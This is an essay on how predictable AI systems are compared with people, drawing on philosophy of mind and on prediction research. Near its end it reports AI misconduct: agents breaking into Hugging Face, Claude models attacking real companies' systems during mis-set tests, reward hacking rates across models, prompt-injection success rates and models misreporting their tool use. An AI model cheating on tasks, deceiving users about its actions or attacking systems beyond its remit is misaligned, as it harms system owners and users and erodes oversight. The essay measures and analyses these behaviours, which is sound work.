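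*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) covers 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models tried for each, in case the original six were an unlucky choice. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Stable facts such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53) were the easiest to predict. Measures that combined several questions were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02. Newer methods or larger datasets might do better, but the median gain in R² over a model with one variable was only 0.01.

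In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the forecasts had missed. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood, but her father later died, and she dropped out of school. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who got 1.75. He was attending an online school and had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out and moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. The death of Bella's father and Charles's move both happened after age nine, when the data used for the forecasts ended, so no method could have found them in that data.

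People look much more predictable in the laboratory. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained further on 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. Judging by its average score, it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and did better than Llama on kinds of experiment that were not in its training data.

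Centaur had an easier task than the teams in the Challenge. It usually had to predict which of a few options a person would choose, and it could see that person's earlier choices in the same session. Its success shows that human choices are partly predictable under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about how well anyone can predict a nine-year-old's life at fifteen.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study of four economic games in which people had tried to predict the choices either of other people or of an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the people's choices correctly 64% of the time but the artificial agent's only 35% of the time, and the study's human participants had shown the same pattern.

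### What people rely on in daily life

A passenger can get into a stranger's taxi without knowing much about the driver, partly because people share needs. A café owner doesn't know what any one customer will do at noon, but he knows that the room will fill up, because people get hungry. Shared needs don't help a forecaster predict AI systems, which don't get hungry or tired. A language model may write as if it did, since it learned from people who do, but a forecaster can't assume that its actions will follow from those words as a person's would.

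Norms are a better guide. The taxi driver learned long ago that passengers expect to go where they ask. Developers likewise train assistants to follow norms, so a user can reasonably expect an assistant to refuse to help with a poisoning. But the driver has practised his norms for years among other people, who corrected him in all sorts of situations. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face respected one boundary and overstepped others, which suggests that the norms people give AI systems can have gaps that a passenger wouldn't expect in a driver's norms.

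Sanctions are an even weaker guide to what a program will do. The passenger can count on the driver knowing that he could lose his licence or go to prison. A fine doesn't deter a program that owns nothing. Developers do penalise bad responses in training, but this changes the system in advance, whereas the threat of a fine gives a person a reason to weigh when he acts. The company that runs the program can lose money or face a lawsuit, so it still has a reason to check what the program does.

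People also learn to predict each other through long acquaintance. Someone who has been married for twenty years can often tell their spouse's mood from the sound of the front door. Nobody has known a language model for that long, and developers tend to replace each model before users get used to it. But millions of people may be using the same model, so what one user discovers about it can help all the others, whereas knowing one person's spouse tells you only a little about anyone else's.

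Forecasters can also run many copies of the same AI system in the same situation, which they can't do with people. Nobody can rerun a person's life with one event changed. An engineer can give 10,000 copies of a travel program the same request and count how many use somebody else's discount code. If 30 do, the rate is probably between 0.2% and 0.4%. If none do, the rate may still be above zero. When each run has probability p of going wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 clean runs, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%. She can also change one detail of the request and run all the copies again to see whether the rate changes.

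Even a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 bad bookings in a million. The estimate also holds only for situations like the one she tested, and a program may behave differently in others, which is a large problem known as distribution shift. Copies of a program also share the same weaknesses, while taxi drivers differ in theirs, so one misleading website could fool most of a thousand copies on the same afternoon.

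### How much of the difficulty is unfamiliarity

None of the formal limits depends on whether the agent is human. Rice's theorem applies equally to a program that a clerk carries out with a pencil, Scriven wrote about people before he extended his argument to computers, and Foster and Young's players could be anyone. Irreducibility may even be a bigger obstacle with people. Although it rules out shortcuts, an engineer can still run a copy of a program on a faster machine and see the result early, which nobody can do with a person. These limits, like Yampolskiy's proof about smarter agents, therefore can't support the claim that AI is unpredictable because it is not human.

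(A) is partly true. Because AI systems are not human, they lack human needs and have little to lose from punishment, so a forecaster lacks two clues that people constantly use without noticing. But the system's norms, its record and its copies still give the forecaster a good deal to go on.

Centaur's 35% accuracy on the artificial agent is the best evidence here that non-human minds are harder to predict than people. But the agent may have been hard to predict either because it was artificial or because Centaur had learned from millions of human choices and few or none like the agent's. Researchers could test this by training a copy of Centaur on many of the agent's choices and seeing how well it predicts new ones. If its accuracy rose to about 64%, the gap would have come mostly from unfamiliarity.

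People learned to predict each other over thousands of generations, and each child still needs years of practice. If developers keep replacing AI systems faster than people can get to know them, users could remain poor at predicting them indefinitely. The cause would be the pace of replacement, which developers can change, rather than anything unknowable about non-human minds.

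## Reading beliefs and goals into a non-human mind

When a taxi driver leaves the motorway one exit early, his passenger guesses that he believes there is a jam ahead and wants to avoid it, so she can predict that he will rejoin the motorway further on. People make guesses like this all day and are mostly right, but they are guessing about minds with much the same senses and needs as their own. If the method worked only because of that similarity, (A) would at least be true of how people usually predict each other.

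### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) calls this method the intentional stance and compares it with two others. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature. She can see, for example, that a branch will break when the snow comes. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it is for. A typist, for example, expects a bell to ring as the typewriter's carriage nears the margin, even if he doesn't know how the bell works. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent. She decides what it believes and wants, then predicts that it will do whatever is most reasonable given those beliefs and desires.

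Dennett's main example of the intentional stance is a chess computer. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design. An opponent could predict the machine's moves better by asking what the best move would be, given its goals and information. That information might include facts about the opponent, such as a fondness for exchanging knights and bishops.

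Dennett admits that predictions of this kind are precarious. The opponent may be wrong about the machine's information, several moves may look equally good, or a flaw in the program may make it play a bad move. But the predictions often come true, and Dennett does not think it matters whether the machine really has beliefs. Someone who prefers to speak of its "information-store" and "goal-specifications" will make the same predictions.

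Explaining behavior by beliefs and goals can look too easy, because people can do it for almost anything. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett discusses a thermostat that closes its switch because it "perceives" that the room is below 65 degrees and "wants" it to be at 65. This explanation is unnecessary, since a diagram of the switch gives the same predictions. An animal, however, searches for food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and Bennett doubts that a purely physiological account would show what these have in common. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they share, and it can allow predictions that nobody could make otherwise.

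Dennett then applies the method to creatures as different from humans as possible. Suppose explorers find things on a distant planet that move, multiply and seem to react to events. If natural selection has been at work there, the creatures will usually respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The explorers can find out what is dangerous or useful to such a creature, estimate which goals would serve its needs, and consider what it would have to know. They can then start ascribing beliefs and desires to it and predict what it will do.

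The explorers assume only that the creatures take in information and act on it sensibly, not that they eat, sleep or run, or that they see by light rather than by radar. Dennett calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". If he is right, the intentional stance can work on a mind that isn't human.

The weakness is that we have to infer beliefs and desires together. Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the left-hand hole and cheese at the right-hand one. We predict that it will go right, because it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat. But a mouse that goes right might instead want to meet the cat and be wrong about which hole the cat is at. We reject the second explanation because mice need to survive, and mice that looked for cats would have left few descendants.

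Dennett says we cannot suppose that the evolved creatures on his imagined planet normally want their own destruction. Forecasters cannot use that assumption to choose between interpretations of an AI system, because natural selection did not shape AI, and a program may shut itself down the moment its task is finished. To use the intentional stance on AI, they need some other starting point, and the most likely one is what the system's developers trained it to do.

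### The lion, the bat and the ocean

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it. Just before this, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but still doesn't understand its people. He adds that this is not because she doesn't know what they are saying to themselves. She lacks the shared practices that give their words and gestures a point, and we would share even less with a lion, whose way of life is far stranger.

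The remark is less discouraging than it sounds, since people can learn practices. It also applies to human beings. In a 1949 letter that Sandis (2025) quotes in *'If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats'*, Wittgenstein complains that people mislead one another by looking so alike. He says that if some of them looked like elephants, cats or fish, nobody would expect them to understand each other.

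Sandis (2015) points out that Wittgenstein was optimistic about knowing other minds but pessimistic about understanding other people. Forecasting mostly requires knowledge rather than understanding. A traveller may never understand why a town falls silent at four o'clock, but after a month there she can predict that it will.

Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, says that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats find their way mainly by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells them only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does. Nagel argues that human imagination is inadequate for understanding what it is like for the bat.

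This limit concerns experience and does not by itself prevent anyone from predicting what a bat will do. Nagel accepts that conscious states cause behaviour, and that people can ascribe general kinds of experience to bats, such as fear and hunger, based on their bodies and behaviour. He sees no comparable obstacle to human scientists learning about the bat's nervous system. He says that Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will. They could then predict people very well without knowing what it is like to be one.

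Nagel says that robots might behave like people and experience nothing. If so, someone could predict a robot and a person equally well without knowing what either feels.

When we cannot imagine another creature's experience, we lose a shortcut for predicting its behavior. A cook who has burned her hand knows from that experience how quickly a guest will let go of a hot pan. A biologist has no similar experience to draw on with bats, so to find out whether a bat will notice a moth, she has to measure how far its sonar reaches. The same loss can occur between people. Nagel remarks that he could not know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth.

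The ocean in Lem's *Solaris* is a much harder case. It produces huge formations that the scientists name mimoids, symmetriads and asymmetriads, and eventually it sends them visitors in human form. As Pierucci and colleagues describe the novel, these phenomena have enough structure for systematic study, but nobody can tell what part they play in the ocean's thinking. A long catalogue may show which formations are common, but it is little use when something new appears, because the scientists cannot identify anything the ocean is trying to achieve.

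If a real mind were like this, the intentional stance would fail, and we could predict the mind only from past regularities and physics. But while a novelist can simply write that a planet is thinking, the scientists in the story have to find evidence for it, and it is not obvious what that evidence could be.

### Whether anyone could recognise a wholly alien mind

The philosopher Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that people or cultures might organise experience so differently that nobody could translate between them. He pointed out that writers who believe in such differences describe them in ordinary language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", but then used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

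Suppose that a linguist meets a stranger who makes sounds she cannot understand. Together with a principle from Davidson's other work, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the sounds are speech, the stranger has beliefs and intentions, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it.
2. The linguist cannot find out what complicated beliefs the stranger has unless she can translate the sounds.
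3. To start translating, she has to match sounds with circumstances. If the stranger makes a certain sound whenever rain begins, she can guess that it is about rain, but only by assuming that he is usually right about such things. This assumption is the principle of charity.
4. If she succeeds, she has found the stranger largely right by her own lights. If she fails completely, she has no evidence that the sounds were speech.

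As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises this argument, we could never have good grounds for concluding that somebody else's beliefs or concepts differ radically from ours.

Davidson also considered whether an interpreter could help. We might be able to translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, while the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian. But we would have to know that the Saturnian speaker was translating. If he told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

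This makes it hard to claim that a mind is radically other. Olivier calls AI "radically other", yet he says that Samantha loves Theodore and that Eunice means fairly well, so he has interpreted them. The argument also counts against (B), because someone who could ascribe no goals to a mind would have no grounds for calling it an enemy.

One objection is that a mind might exist even if nobody could recognise it. Davidson's argument concerns the evidence an interpreter could have, and that alone doesn't show that no mind exists. If a cloud of gas were thinking, we would probably treat it as weather. It could still kill people, and forecasters would have to rely on the physical stance, predicting its behaviour from physical laws.

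*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines another of Nagel's objections. Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never grasp certain things other adults understand. Similarly, there might be beings as far above us as we are above those people, with thoughts we could never have. Edward finds this objection incomplete because it explains why the idea of thoughts beyond our reach is attractive but doesn't answer the reasons philosophers such as Davidson have given for rejecting it.

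Edward's own example is a child who knows how to play chess and is watching a game when one player resigns. The others tell her that his opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show her how on the board, but she can't follow. She has the concepts she needs, such as king and move, but the explanation is too hard for her. In the same way, a superior mind might state truths using concepts we have, and we might still be unable to understand them. This does not contradict Davidson, because a person may be able to translate every word of a proof she can't understand.

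As with the club player and the champion, the child can know the result without following the moves. But to predict the result of an AI's actions, people would need to know its goals.

Davidson's argument gives little help in predicting how an AI will treat people, because the principle of charity, as used here, concerns what a speaker takes to be true. A burglar and a householder can agree about where the silver is, when the family goes to bed and which window doesn't lock. They have to agree about a good deal for the burglary to work. An interpreter who finds an AI largely right about the world has therefore learned very little about whether it cares what happens to people.

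Davidson treated partial failures of translation separately from total ones. The argument against a wholly alien mind does not rule out a mind that people can mostly interpret but that has a few concepts they cannot understand. Even one such concept would be enough to cause trouble if the mind's treatment of people depended on it.

### Degrees of difference

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman suggested in 1984 that we think of a space of possible minds, with no single line between things that have minds and things that don't, and no smooth scale from one to the other. Radical alterity, by contrast, makes it sound as if a mind is either like ours or beyond us. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) mention Sloman's idea in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, and say that if artificial minds are possible, there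 is no reason to assume their organisation would resemble ours.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, described such a space in the essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016), with one axis for how human-like a being is and another for its capacity for consciousness. A being could be very strange but richly conscious, or rather like a person but not conscious at all. The consciousness axis is less useful to forecasters, for the reasons that came up with Nagel's bat. They would do better to split the human-likeness axis into separate axes for goals, concepts, senses and needs.

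Octopuses are a good test because they differ from us in several ways. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago, most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, and it can taste with its suckers. Yet a diver who sees a hungry octopus near a crab can reasonably predict that it will try to eat the crab. Knowing that the octopus needs to eat and to avoid being eaten helps her predict its behavior more than any guess about what it is like to taste with an arm.

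Bears are much more like us. Hikers predict that a mother will defend her cubs and that a bear that finds food at a campsite will probably come back. These predictions are statistical, so hikers can't be sure what a particular bear will do on a given night. In 2003, for example, a bear in Alaska killed Timothy Treadwell, who campaigned for bears. Still, hikers know enough to make noise on the trail and keep their food out of reach.

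Bears have more familiar minds than octopuses but are much more dangerous, so strangeness is not a good reason to expect harm. How dangerous a bear is depends on its strength and what it wants, and we can find out a good deal about both.

Researchers can also study animals without attributing beliefs or goals to them. Pierucci and colleagues describe how sperm whales vary the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of their calls in structured ways, although nobody knows what much of this variation is for. One computer system has learned to pick out notes, syllables and phrases from recordings of canary song without human labels. Another maps smells by how alike people find them, and the map also predicts receptor, nerve cell and behavioural responses to smells in distantly related species. None of these researchers had to translate what the animals were expressing or share their experience.

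A new AI system gives forecasters neither the long acquaintance nor the evolved needs that help them with animals.

### Distinctions that nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues think language models might use distinctions that humans have no concept for, which they call "xeno-representations". These would be something like Lem's ocean on a small scale. The researchers begin with a counting argument about how many distinctions are possible.

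A neural network's internal state at any point in its calculation is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A property of the network is any set of these states. For instance, all the states in which it is about to refuse a request make up one property, and so does any random assortment of states. A description is a finite string of symbols, and we can number all possible descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on by listing them from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order.

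Now suppose each unit can take any value in a continuous range, so there are infinitely many states. We can build a new set from an endless sequence of different states. The first state goes in exactly when the property named by description 1 leaves it out, the second exactly when the property named by description 2 leaves it out, and so on. The new set differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description names it. This is Georg Cantor's theorem that an infinite set has more subsets than anyone can number, and the argument resembles Turing's program that does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts.

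Real networks store their numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. With N states there are 2^N properties, and in principle someone could name each one by listing the states that have it, but the lists can be very long. A toy network of 20 units that are either on or off has 2^20 states, or 1,048,576, and specifying an arbitrary property may take a yes or no for each state. With 300 such units there would be more states than atoms in the observable universe. For real models, then, the conclusion is only that most possible properties have no description short enough to be useful.

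The argument shows very little about AI in particular. If the mercury in a thermometer can stand at any height in a continuous range, the thermometer also has more properties than anyone can name, yet nobody finds thermometers hard to understand. The same is true of a human brain if its states vary continuously. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in what the system does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and they count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and the model uses it. The counting argument therefore cannot show that a model has any representations beyond human concepts.

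They do expect a large overlap between a model's concepts and ours, because it learned mostly from human writing. They ask why researchers who look inside models keep finding familiar concepts, such as places, feelings and refusal, when so many others are possible. One possible answer is that people go looking for these. To train a probe, a small program that detects a feature in a network's internal state, a researcher usually needs examples that people have labelled. This is a reasonable warning about the search, but it only explains why strange concepts could have gone unnoticed and gives no reason to think they are there.

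The most useful part of the paper for forecasters is its distinction between locating a representation and understanding it. Researchers have already done both with refusal. They found a direction in a model's internal states that they could connect with refusing. The model refused much less often when they removed this direction and more often when they added it.

Pierucci and colleagues think researchers could sometimes show that a pattern inside a model affects its behavior without being able to say what the pattern means. They would look for a pattern that appears reliably in certain contexts and check that changing it changes what the model does. They would also make random changes of the same size, to check whether any disturbance has the same effect, and then repeat the test on new data. If the pattern passed but attempts to interpret it kept giving different answers, it would be a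 candidate for a xeno-representation. The paper's examples are hypothetical.

Suppose engineers found such a pattern in the travel program, and it nearly always appeared just before the program used somebody else's discount code. They could block the pattern or have it trigger an alarm without knowing what it stood for. Sailors similarly used falling barometers to predict storms long before meteorologists could explain the connection. But without knowing what the pattern meant, the engineers would have trouble predicting which new situations would set it off.

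### A mind that writes like a person

A language model writes fluent, considerate English, and it has nothing in its appearance to remind readers that it isn't human, as Wittgenstein's talking lion would. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to see a human-like mind behind such text, as people see faces in clouds. People do this with more than text. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched an animation of simple geometric shapes described pursuit, conflict and escape.

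The review also describes an evolutionary explanation from the psychologist Justin Barrett, who argued that people detect agents too readily because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one wastes only a few seconds. If he is right, this habit may lead people to suspect a hidden enemy on little evidence, which could help explain why (B) feels natural.

Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current AI systems have the kind of agency that people attribute to them. They leave open whether an artificial system could have a mind quite unlike ours, and warn that in that case familiar behavioural analogies may be unreliable. When a person apologises, looks upset and offers to pay for the damage, we expect them to be more careful next time. We may learn much less from a language model's apology about what it will do next, because we learned the link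 between apologising and taking care from people.

This warning does not rule out the intentional stance, which makes no claim about what a thing is like inside, but forecasters should be careful about which signs they use to infer beliefs and goals. They also need to know whether there is one stable set of goals to infer. Freire and colleagues cite findings that the values a model expresses can change a great deal with the wording of a question, and that its moral judgements may not be consistent across cases. But Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Mazeika and others, who found that models' independently sampled choices between options form fairly coherent preferences. The two findings are compatible if a model is consistent about some things and easily swayed on others, and a forecaster would have to find out which are which.

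An incident from 2026 shows that a model's own words can be misleading. Pierucci and colleagues describe several cybersecurity tests in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The evaluators had set up the tests wrongly, and the models reached real companies' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite coming across substantial evidence that it was on the real internet.

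As with the mouse, the model's behaviour fits two pairs of belief and goal. The more obvious reading is that the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation and would not have attacked real systems. The other is that it registered the evidence that the systems were real but gave no weight to whose they were. The difference matters a great deal to the systems' owners, and the two readings predict different behaviour. If only the mistaken belief kept the attack going, the model should stop once the evidence is plain. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the attacks did not reliably stop. The company also cautioned against inferring what Claude had believed only from what it wrote.

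## Predicting from past behaviour

Forecasters who rely on past behaviour often find explanations that fit the record but predict different future behaviour, as with the two readings of Claude Mythos 5's attacks.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far such explanations can disagree. They assume the agent acts on a world model, a picture of what causes what that includes the likely results of the agent's possible actions. The agent only has to behave as if it had a world model, just as Dennett's chess computer only has to behave as if it had beliefs.

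An agent is grounded in a setting if its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision it could make there. In a new situation, the agent is weakly predictable if an observer who has only the record of its past behaviour can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

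### Two treatments and a new drug

The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either good or poor. Patients are split equally among five kinds, but nobody can see which kind a patient belongs to. The kind stands for everything the medical notes leave out, such as fitness.

The system has tried both treatments on many patients and knows how often each one works. Of the patients on A, 20% had good blood pressure and recovered, 20% had good blood pressure and did not recover, 20% had poor blood pressure and recovered, and 40% had poor blood pressure and did not recover. Of the patients on B, 40% had good blood pressure and all of them recovered, 20% had poor blood pressure and recovered, and 40% had poor blood pressure and did not recover. B therefore cures 60% of patients and A only 40%,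 so a system that aims to cure as many as possible will choose B.

Doctors now want to use the system for people who also take a new drug that gives everybody good blood pressure. The table shows two world models the system might have.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug (model 1) | Recovers with the drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
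| 1 | good | on B | on B | on B |
| 2 | poor | on B | on neither | on A |
| 3 | poor | on A | on B | on A |
| 4 | good | on either | on either | on either |
| 5 | poor | on neither | on B | on A |
| Cured by A / by B | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models make the same predictions about what happens without the drug, so every past patient fits both equally well. With the drug, a system with model 1 will choose B, and a system with model 2 will choose A.

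Bellot and colleagues also calculate how strongly the system could prefer either treatment. Kinds 1 and 4 already had good blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. B cures both kinds, and A cures only kind 4. Nobody has ever seen the other three kinds, 60% of all patients, with good blood pressure, so either treatment might cure all of them or none. With the drug, then, B cures between 40% and 100% of patients, and A cures between 20% and 80%. The smallest possible lead of each treatment over the other is

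B − A: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

A − B: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

An observer could rule out A if the first number were above zero, because B would then be better under every world model that fits the record. She could rule out B if the second were above zero. Since both are negative, she can't rule out either treatment, and the system is not even weakly predictable. The record still provides some information, since both numbers would be −1 without it, and with it they slightly favour B.

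### What the theorem requires

The paper's first theorem covers any change that, like the drug, sets some feature of the situation to a fixed value. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when the best result the record allows for it is worse than the worst result the record allows for some other decision. If no decision can be ruled out, there are two world models that fit the record and lead to different choices.

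In the medical example, the observer can predict that the system will go on choosing B only if B's lead among patients who already have good blood pressure, counted as a percentage of all patients, is larger than the percentage of patients who don't. The lead is 20 points and 60% of patients don't have good blood pressure, so the observer can't make that prediction. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had good blood pressure from the start, and that B cured all of them and A only half. B's lead would be 45 points, more than the 10% of patients without good blood pressure, and the observer could predict that the system would go on choosing B. The more often an agent has already met the new conditions, the more an observer can predict from its past behaviour.

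The new drug is a mild case of distribution shift, since the observer knows exactly what it changes. Suppose instead that the system moves to a hospital where 90% of patients have good blood pressure, compared with 40% before, and nobody knows why. The bounds fall to about −0.55 and −1, because whatever caused the difference may also affect how the treatments work. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, no record, however long, can rule out any decision. The bounds are tighter if the observer has watched the agent in several settings where some of the conditions already differed.

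The theorem assumes that the agent is grounded and always takes the decision its world model ranks highest. It also assumes that the observer can measure what the agent is trying to achieve, which here is recovery. The bounds get looser when Bellot and colleagues relax these assumptions. If the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the bounds are −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two ideas are related, both bounds fall to −1. An engineer who can't tell whether her robot learned to solve mazes or to seek out red floors is in much the same position.

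These results concern what a forecaster can predict with certainty. The theorem covers every world model that fits the record, however odd, regardless of how likely each one is. Doctors who know how blood pressure affects the disease would find some of these models much more plausible than others, and Bellot and colleagues show that suitable assumptions about causes also tighten the bounds. A forecaster who can't rule out treatment A may therefore still have good reason to predict B.

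On a common definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to another group, for example if a woman had been a man. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of an agent's behaviour is compatible with the agent believing its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, and that no record can show it believes they are even close to fair. A record does put some limits on what the agent believes about how much harm it does.

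These proofs apply to any agent whose conduct a world model can represent, whether human or machine. A human doctor who had treated the same patients would leave observers with the same −0.4 and −0.8. The observers could ask her what she thought the drug would do, but they could also ask the AI system, and either way they would be relying on more than past treatments. The theorem therefore gives no support to (A), only to the claim that, for all agents, conduct in one setting does not by itself determine conduct in another.

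### Why conduct does not fix goals

Bellot and colleagues mostly take the agent's goal as known and its beliefs as unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann instead consider an observer who knows what an agent does in every possible situation and wants to work out its goal.

Past behaviour is hard to interpret because it depends both on what an agent wants and on how well it pursues it. A father who loses every game of chess to his daughter may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be a good player who wants her to win. An observer can make any behaviour fit any goal by changing the assumption about how rational the agent is. For example, an agent that perfectly pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst available means. An agent that wants nothing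 and follows a fixed rule could also behave the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, isn't enough to work out what someone wants from their behaviour, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any. The true account of a person, with her particular aims and mistakes, is probably longer than the claim that she wants nothing and just follows a rule. Observers therefore have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and people do this all the time without noticing. For example, when a man walks into a glass door, people assume he didn't mean to hit it.

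As long as the agent stays the same, a forecaster can ignore this problem, because the rival explanations all predict the same conduct. Their predictions differ when the agent's abilities change. If the father takes lessons, the first explanation predicts that he will start winning, and the second that he will keep losing. Likewise, an AI system that harms people through clumsiness should do less harm as it improves, while one that gives their welfare no weight may do more. Without further assumptions, a record of harm therefore can't show whether the harm was accidental, indifferent or hostile.

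This difficulty is again not specific to AI. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing mainly about how hard it is to work out what people want, since people are irrational and an AI system would have to learn their preferences.

### How often AI agents cheat

People who use an AI system often want to know how frequently it misbehaves, which they can measure by counting. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of leading models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's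 Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These rates are usable estimates of how likely a model is to cheat, though Olivier thought that nobody could attach even a probability to what AI will do. They also differ too much between models for a single forecast about "AI". Averaging the best and worst of these models gives a cheating rate of about 32%, which is 40 times the true rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and about half the true rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A person choosing a travel program should want the rate for the model it uses.

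A low rate for one kind of misconduct doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to read, such as a web page. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so the success rate of first attempts may be far below that of twentieth attempts.

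One failure in 25 attempts would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% presumably means Gray Swan ran each scenario many times. As with the travel program, repeated runs provide little evidence about situations nobody thought to test.

Even the lowest rate can matter to someone who uses an agent every day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that agents meet such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work. At 0.8% each, 100 independent opportunities would give about a 55% chance of at least one case.

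Counts of past misconduct also depend on how many cases are detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies conduct as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses a language model to read each run and flag such cases. Since this monitor may miss some, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

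### Forecasts that someone checked

Rates of misconduct measured in a laboratory are useful to the public only if they resemble the rates after release, and few developers had published a comparison. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made one for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a language model judged whether the reply contained any of 20 kinds of misconduct, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. After the release, they used the same judge on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

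The forecasts were fairly good. When the rate of a kind of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older approach, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some kinds of misconduct. For those, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others.

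Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the one before it. For GPT-5.4, their method was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct but no better on average. It was most useful where the rate changed substantially, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such cases. This is disappointing for the method but quite encouraging for prediction, since one model's record was often a decent guide to the next model's behaviour.

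The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers expected about 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, rather than from users asking new kinds of question. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, users did not change their habits drastically between one GPT-5 model and the next, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

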